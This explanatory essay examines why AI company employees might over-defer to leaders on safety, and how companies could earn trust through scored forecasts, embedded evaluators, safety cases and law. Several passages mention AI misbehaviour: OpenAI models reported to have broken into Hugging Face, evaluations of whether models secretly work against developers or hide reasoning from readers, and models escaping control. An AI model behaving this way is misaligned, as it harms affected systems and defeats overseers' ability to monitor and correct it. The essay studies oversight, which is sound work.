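In the comments on his post, an Anthropic employee who owns shares said they hardly ever thought about the shares' value when arguing for safety measures that would cost the company money. The employee thought colleagues' opinions and the comfort of a high-status job were much stronger biases. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Nisbett and Wilson's finding that students didn't notice the halo effect in their own ratings supports that reply.

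Promising to give the shares away doesn't remove the conflict. According to another commenter, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their shares. With that match, $500,000 of donated shares becomes $2 million for charity, all of which depends on the company doing well. The most generous employees may therefore have the most to lose from a decision that hurts the share price.

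Employees may also overestimate how many reasonable people agree with them. Suppose 1,000 qualified people are evenly split on whether a company makes the world safer. If 20 per cent of the believers join the company but only 2 per cent of the doubters do, it will employ 100 believers and 10 doubters. About 91 per cent of a new employee's colleagues will then believe the company makes the world safer, compared with half of the wider group.

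### How a roomful of people can ignore their own evidence

Colleagues also hear one another's opinions before forming their own. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can cause what they called an *information cascade*, in which a group ignores most of what its members know, even if everyone is honest and rational.

Suppose 25 employees each examine a new model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each examination has a 70 per cent chance of pointing to the right answer, and the errors are independent. The employees then speak in turn, each saying "safe" or "dangerous" according to which seems more likely. Anyone who finds the two equally likely follows their own evidence.

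The first person has evidence that makes her 70 per cent confident that the model is safe, so she says "safe". The second person's evidence agrees, and combining it with hers makes him 84 per cent confident, so he says "safe" too. The third person has found signs of danger, which cancel out one of the two earlier opinions. That leaves him 70 per cent confident that the model is safe, so he also says "safe". He is reasoning correctly, but anyone who hears only his answer won't learn that he found signs of danger.

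The fourth person can work out that the third would have said "safe" whatever he had found, so she learns nothing from his answer. That leaves her in the same position he was in, so she will also say "safe" whatever she finds, as will everyone after her. Even if all 23 people after the first two found signs of danger, the group would still declare the model safe by 25 to 0.

A respected leader who speaks first makes this worse. If the staff think the leader is right 90 per cent of the time, even the second person to speak should ignore their own evidence, and the group's verdict is then just the leader's opinion. The table compares this with a private vote, in which everyone writes down an answer before hearing anyone else's.

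| How the group decides | Chance that its verdict is wrong |
|---|---|
| 25 employees speak in turn | 16% |
| A leader who is right 90% of the time speaks first | 10% |
| The staff think the leader is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 70% | 30% |
| 25 employees vote privately and the majority wins | 2% |

In this example, a private vote among ordinary employees is more reliable than an excellent leader. The third row shows how a halo effect could harm a company, because staff who overrate their leader's judgement do worse than if the leader had kept quiet.

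People can also prevent a cascade by giving more than a one-word verdict. If the third person had said "70 per cent safe" when the others expected his confidence to rise, they could have worked out that his own evidence was unfavourable. Describing what he found would have been better still.

A private vote can't correct an error that everybody shares, such as relying on the same flawed test. People also don't behave exactly as the model predicts. In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it by having students guess which of two urns an experimenter was drawing from, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could. But Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that people rely on their own evidence more than they should, going against it only when it is more than about twice as likely to be wrong as right. This helps the group, though it makes the individual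 less accurate. However, the students had no boss present and nothing to lose by disagreeing.

### Why people don't speak up to their superiors

In a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting and finance. Eighty-five per cent recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They often feared that others would see them as troublemakers.

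The best-known research on this question comes from aviation, where the *authority gradient* means the difference in status between a captain and the rest of the crew. In March 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off in fog at Tenerife while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain, one of the airline's most senior instructors, answered emphatically that it was, and the engineer didn't press the point. The planes collided, killing 583 people.

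In a 1971 simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach to landing, and about a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the first officer didn't take over in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reviewed 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew had made serious errors. The captain had been flying in about four-fifths of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying fairly equally. One explanation is that first officers are more hesitant to correct captains than captains are to correct them. Captains may also take the controls when conditions are difficult, which would explain some of the difference.

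Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, training that teaches junior crew to challenge errors and captains to invite challenges. In 2008, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of this training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. It is much harder to show that the training prevents accidents, because accidents are rare and airlines were also improving many other things.

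Short courses may not be enough to get people to speak up. Daniel Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation in which colleagues made questionable decisions. Those who had already taken the workshop challenged their colleagues no more than the others did.

A study of mountaineers suggests why successful organisations might tolerate a steep hierarchy. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015) analysed more than 5,000 Himalayan expeditions. Those from countries with more hierarchical cultures got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died. Countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that hierarchy was the cause. But the pattern disappeared among solo climbers, as we would expect if the cause was how team members treat one another. If AI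 companies are similar, strong deference to leaders could help a company build models quickly but also make it more dangerous.

Employees should be careful about taking comfort when nobody objects. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of ten colleagues independently has an even chance of noticing. If everyone who notices speaks up, the chance that all ten stay silent is only about one in 1,000. If only a fifth of those who notice speak up, that chance rises to 35 per cent. Leaders can also overrule people who do object, as happened to a booster engineer before the Challenger launch and to David Lochridge at OceanGate.

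### Kokotajlo and the "right to warn"

Silence from people who have left a company can be just as misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

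After Vox revealed the practice that May, OpenAI dropped it and said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

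Before May 2024, an OpenAI employee might have noticed that few former colleagues criticised the company and concluded that they had seen nothing worrying. Once the employee learned about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with departing staff, that silence was very weak evidence.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the 13 still worked at OpenAI, and two others had worked at Google DeepMind rather than OpenAI, though a news report on the letter, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, described them all as former OpenAI employees. Six signed anonymously, which is some evidence that they thought signing by name was risky.

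In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. This last request is the most contentious, because a frightened employee could be wrong and could reveal information that helps criminals or competitors.

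### Coxon's resignation and the people who stayed

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 in a different sort of protest. He had done pretraining research for three years, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, but neither company's investors would have welcomed his message.

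Coxon said OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation therefore rests on a forecast of how the company will behave and a judgement about acceptable risk, rather than a report of hidden wrongdoing. Colleagues who had been there longer were in a better position to judge what Anthropic would do under pressure.

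Some of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, concluded that the disagreement was never about the facts.

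An employee who accepted everything Anthropic's leaders said about the size of the danger could still resign, because the leaders' expertise doesn't settle whether the company should help create it. But those who left and those who stayed do disagree on one factual question, whether Anthropic's presence makes a catastrophe less likely.

Carlsmith gives the fullest case for joining Anthropic. He thinks AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because a leading company can test safety methods on advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits he is less sure of his overall judgement than he would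 like to be.

Carlsmith also argues that his own job could be worth doing even if the company as a whole did harm. A critic could reply that respected safety researchers make a company look trustworthy and so help it attract staff and avoid regulation. Carlsmith takes this seriously, and published his reservations partly so that people wouldn't read his decision as a general endorsement. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his work there, and said he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave.

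Other employees could copy one of Carlsmith's precautions. He wrote down his views before he joined, so he and his friends will be able to check whether those views drift towards his colleagues'.

### A letter that the bosses signed too

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, AI company employees published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that progress deliberately. One version had 1,171 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300.

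The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause later, with support from a third party, rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and OpenAI endorsed its aim in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so it shouldn't be counted as 1,171 employees defying their bosses. This support made signing much safer than signing the 2024 letter, and some people may have signed because their leaders or friends had. The letter does show that leaders at competing companies were willing to say publicly that competition limits how careful they can be. An employee whose manager says everything is under control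 can point to that.

The personal comments beneath the letter are better evidence than the number of signatures. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. Surprise from someone whose job is to measure capabilities is more informative than another signature on a cautiously worded statement.

### What the law protects

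California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses some of the complaints in the 2024 letter. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

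Employees can take these concerns to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate, and companies can't forbid this by contract. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

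The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It doesn't cover posts on social media or interviews with journalists. An employee who thinks the whole race is reckless would struggle to describe that as a specific danger. Another California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a supervisor, but it doesn't help someone whose company is doing something dangerous but legal.

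Employees who are considering a report should first talk to their own lawyer, since a company's lawyers represent the company. Whether the law protects employees can depend on exactly what they say and to whom.

### Questions an employee can ask

Leaders may have seen results from other teams or talked to governments and competitors, and an employee should give that information some weight even without seeing it. But when leaders say an employee would agree if they had seen the same information, somebody can usually check that claim. If the details are too sensitive to share widely, a trusted colleague on the safety team could look at them. If the leaders have the same evidence as the employee and are simply more comfortable with the risk, the employee has much less reason to defer.

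*Would leaders say in advance what would change their minds?* A commenter on Carlsmith's post quotes a personal answer from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it was trying to. If it was unclear whether the AI was malign, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or only make them laugh. This is more useful than a promise to be careful, because colleagues can ask now what would count as a concrete sign. But a company is most likely to face the unclear case, where his answer depends on a political judgement he would make at the time.

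In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had recently become convinced companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. It is a good sign when a leader changes his mind and explains why. But he had also said that the advances were coming roughly when he expected, so an employee could fairly ask what had surprised him and how much more it would take for him to stop.

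Employees can test their view of a leader's decision by asking what they would think of it at a rival company. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. An Anthropic employee could ask how they would have reacted if OpenAI had done that and given the same reasons. Removing the company's name and showing the decision to a friend who works elsewhere would be an even better test.

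The comparison can also reveal that employees are too hard on their rivals. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. The usual argument for racing is that otherwise a less responsible company will win. If the staff of three companies all believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least two groups are wrong, and each has much the same reasons for thinking it is the one that is right.

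## What could a company do to earn deference on safety?

If every company's staff think theirs is the responsible one, outsiders need evidence that a careless company couldn't easily produce. A record of safety judgements that other people have checked would be much better evidence than success at building AI, which careless companies can also achieve. A company can start such a record at any time.

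### Forecasts that outsiders can score

Most of what companies publish about safety is hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls their claims about losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, so she has seen more of the companies' evidence than most critics.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less precise in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private version that one important indicator implied 1.97. The public statement may have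 been accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. If Anthropic had published a number and a range, readers would have known this and could have scored the estimate later.

Before each release, a company could publish about 20 forecasts, each with a probability, a deadline and a named outsider to judge the result. For example, it might give a 90 per cent chance that nobody will publish, within three months, a way to get the model to do more than five of 100 blocked tasks.

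Even a record this short can be informative. The table compares a calibrated company with an overconfident one whose "90 per cent" forecasts come true only 70 per cent of the time.

| Forecasts that come true, out of 20 | Calibrated company | Overconfident company |
|---|---|---|
| 14 or fewer | 1% | 58% |
| 15 to 17 | 31% | 38% |
| 18 or more | 68% | 4% |

The overconfident company is about 50 times more likely than the calibrated one to score 14 or lower, and the calibrated company is about 19 times more likely to score 18 or higher. Scores in between do little to distinguish the two, so some companies would need a second batch.

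These figures assume that the forecasts succeed or fail independently, but twenty forecasts about one model could all fail because of the same mistaken belief about it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the twenty provide about as much evidence as four independent forecasts. A company should therefore spread its forecasts over several models and subjects.

A company could also cheat by choosing easy questions. Suppose it gives each of 20 forecasts a 90 per cent chance of coming true. If ten are near-certainties and the other ten come true 70 per cent of the time, it should expect to get 17 right, close to the 18 expected of a calibrated forecaster. It can also make some forecasts come true, for example by predicting that it will find fewer than ten serious failures and then not looking very hard. It would be safer for outsiders to write the questions and for independent forecasters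 to answer them too, so that everyone can compare their Brier scores with the company's.

Forecasts like these can support measurements, claims about safeguards and short-range predictions. A company can also forecast its own conduct, for example by giving a 95 per cent chance that it will publish its next risk report by March. But a good forecasting score can't show that a risk is worth taking, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave little reason to rely on such scores for forecasts of catastrophe.

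Forecasting costs very little money. A bigger concern for the company is that forecasts that turn out badly would embarrass it and perhaps cause trouble with investors. Some forecasts might also reveal to attackers where a safeguard is weakest. The company could give those to an outside body before the release and publish them once it had fixed the weakness.

### Evaluators inside the company

Forecasts don't help with dangers that nobody thought to ask about. Outside evaluators might notice such dangers, but until recently they often saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their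 most capable internal models for a pilot study, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR employee-like access, which it compared to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it designs its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

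METR published two reports on Anthropic in November, but the assessment behind them began in August under looser terms, which let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

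So far METR has agreed with Anthropic's main conclusions but criticised the evidence for them. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

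In November METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models had posed a low catastrophic risk. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

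Anthropic deserves some credit for opening itself to this criticism and for reaching conclusions that METR, an informed outsider, shared. But a company that reaches a sound conclusion from weak evidence could easily be wrong next time. METR's agreement is also expert judgement rather than proof, since no later event has shown that the risk was low.

### What OpenAI agreed to

In September Sam Altman promised that evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

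| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) | The first phase covers only that run |
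| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms of OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators protect the evaluators in some ways. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months and can publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment for its six-week project and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI pays for the computing power and has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

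Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the project and praises the choice of evaluators, but concludes that the project doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

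The ban on publishing results about internal models seems especially serious because the Hugging Face attack began in a test inside OpenAI. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report. That could prevent harm, but people outside won't see the results, so they can't credit or blame OpenAI for them.

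Outside evaluators are best at supporting measurements and claims about safeguards. With good access, they can also check whether a company keeps its promises, because they can see what it does when a deadline approaches. They can improve a forecast by testing its assumptions, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

A company can game an evaluation by choosing the questions, keeping evaluators away from the most worrying model, or redacting so much that readers can't follow the reasoning. Evaluation also takes up skilled staff's time, gives more people the chance to leak secrets, and could become expensive. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to do this work.

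### Who checks the evaluators?

In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic admits that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a reason to want people to think AI is safe.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't independent, even though it takes no cash from AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a lot. Its parent organisation got money from a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement,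 whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Gyges goes too far in calling the comparison with bank examiners a malicious lie. METR disclosed the social ties itself, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence twice. People with no connection to the industry might also lack the skill to do the work. But Gyges's point about authority is strong. METR's independence will face a much harder test if it ever concludes that Anthropic should stop training a valuable model.

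The quality of the evaluators matters a great deal, and good and poor ones might write equally reassuring reports. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If an evaluator who would find nine out of ten such faults reports no fault, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the evaluator would find only three out of ten, it falls only to 15 per cent.

One way to test evaluators is to plant faults in a model and count how many each evaluator finds. This is only a partial test, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Someone other than the company could also assign the evaluators, perhaps by lot, so that they wouldn't lose their next job for writing a harsh report.

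Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether they investigated well. She admits that this won't always be possible. Anthropic's redactions in November show the difficulty, because they removed the evidence readers needed to check METR's reasoning. Anthropic may have been right to keep it secret, because publishing it could have helped competitors speed up. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell how many of them were necessary.

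### Safety cases

A company could write a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A list of test results leaves readers to work out for themselves what the results imply about safety. Teller's reactor committee asked designers for something similar to a safety case when it made them describe the worst plausible accident. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

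Apollo's work at OpenAI suggests what the steps might be for AI. Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the model no incentive to undermine its developers, that strong tests can't provoke it into trying, that it hasn't tried during internal use, and that anyone reading its reasoning would notice if it did. If the last claim is false, the lack of suspicious reasoning in tests or internal use is much weaker evidence. A good safety case makes it clear when claims depend on each other in this way.

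It can also expose false precision. Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and claims that both fail together only 1 per cent of the time. That is correct if the failures are independent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that both rely on the same false assumption, such as that a model's written reasoning is honest, the chance that both fail is about 6 per cent. A critic can find this shared assumption without running any tests, and doing so raises the estimated risk about sixfold.

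Safety cases can support claims about safeguards and some forecasts. They are less useful for judgements of acceptable risk, though they require a company to state what it means by "safe enough". Readers can then reject that standard even if they accept the rest of the argument.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the author usually knows the desired conclusion before starting. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently completed a safety case, and an outside adviser had approved it. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company could make the same mistake after several releases without a catastrophe.

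A more basic objection is that AI companies probably won't produce strong safety cases when those cases matter most. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued this in January 2025, assuming very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A convincing argument that the risk is very low could take a long time to develop, and a company that waited for one would fall behind competitors that didn't. Cotra adds that scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to seize control. She thinks companies and evaluators should first produce far more evidence, rather than verify the claims companies make now.

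This objection is convincing for claims about catastrophe. But a weak safety case can still be useful, because other people can see where it fails. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and noticed that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate it completely. METR could hardly have found that gap if Anthropic had only said that the risk was very low.

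A company could also publish a safety case that fails. It might say that it couldn't show the risk to be below 1 per cent, and explain why it was releasing the model anyway. That admission would go against the company's own interest, and it would let the public argue about whether the reasons were good enough. But the drawbacks are considerable. Writing a serious case can take skilled people months, the details may help attackers, and lawyers will worry about how a candid sentence would sound in court.

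### Legal duties

Companies can do all of this voluntarily, but they can also stop doing it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, and OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Altman had promised. A law can make it harder for a company to abandon a commitment that has become expensive to keep.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. One version of the limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of this wait on itself. The proposed wait may be longer because Anthropic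 thinks it can accept more delay if its competitors have to wait too.

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposals *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests rather than the public's. Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

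There is good reason to worry about capture, because safety rules often cost a small company about as much as a large one. If audits cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend 50%. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most powerful models. Karpf (2026) raises a different concern in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself.

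The accusation fits the waiting period less well than it fits the audits. The waiting period would bind the leading company first, so if Anthropic is in the lead, it would be slowing itself down. But competitors would face the same wait once their models became strong enough, so Anthropic might keep its lead. To judge which effect is larger, lawmakers would need to know how quickly followers can copy a leader, and they should get that estimate from someone other than the companies.

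*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had already asked in September why companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they slowed some of their training to improve safety. But one company can't make its rivals slow down. Sacks's question is therefore a fair challenge to a company that does nothing while it waits for a law, but a weaker argument against passing one.

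Legal duties are especially useful for backing a company's promises. They can also make its measurements more believable if it faces penalties for reporting false ones, as Cruise did when it left out what its car had done to a pedestrian. They don't make anyone better at forecasting. No amount of expertise entitles a company to decide how much danger a private business may impose on the public, but a legislature can decide that on the public's behalf.

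Companies can still game a law by training a model just weak enough to avoid the definition of "much stronger", or by hiring the regulator's best staff. A bad rule may also stay in force for years after the technology has changed, and delays can hold back useful products along with dangerous ones. In the United States, most of these problems are still hypothetical. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.
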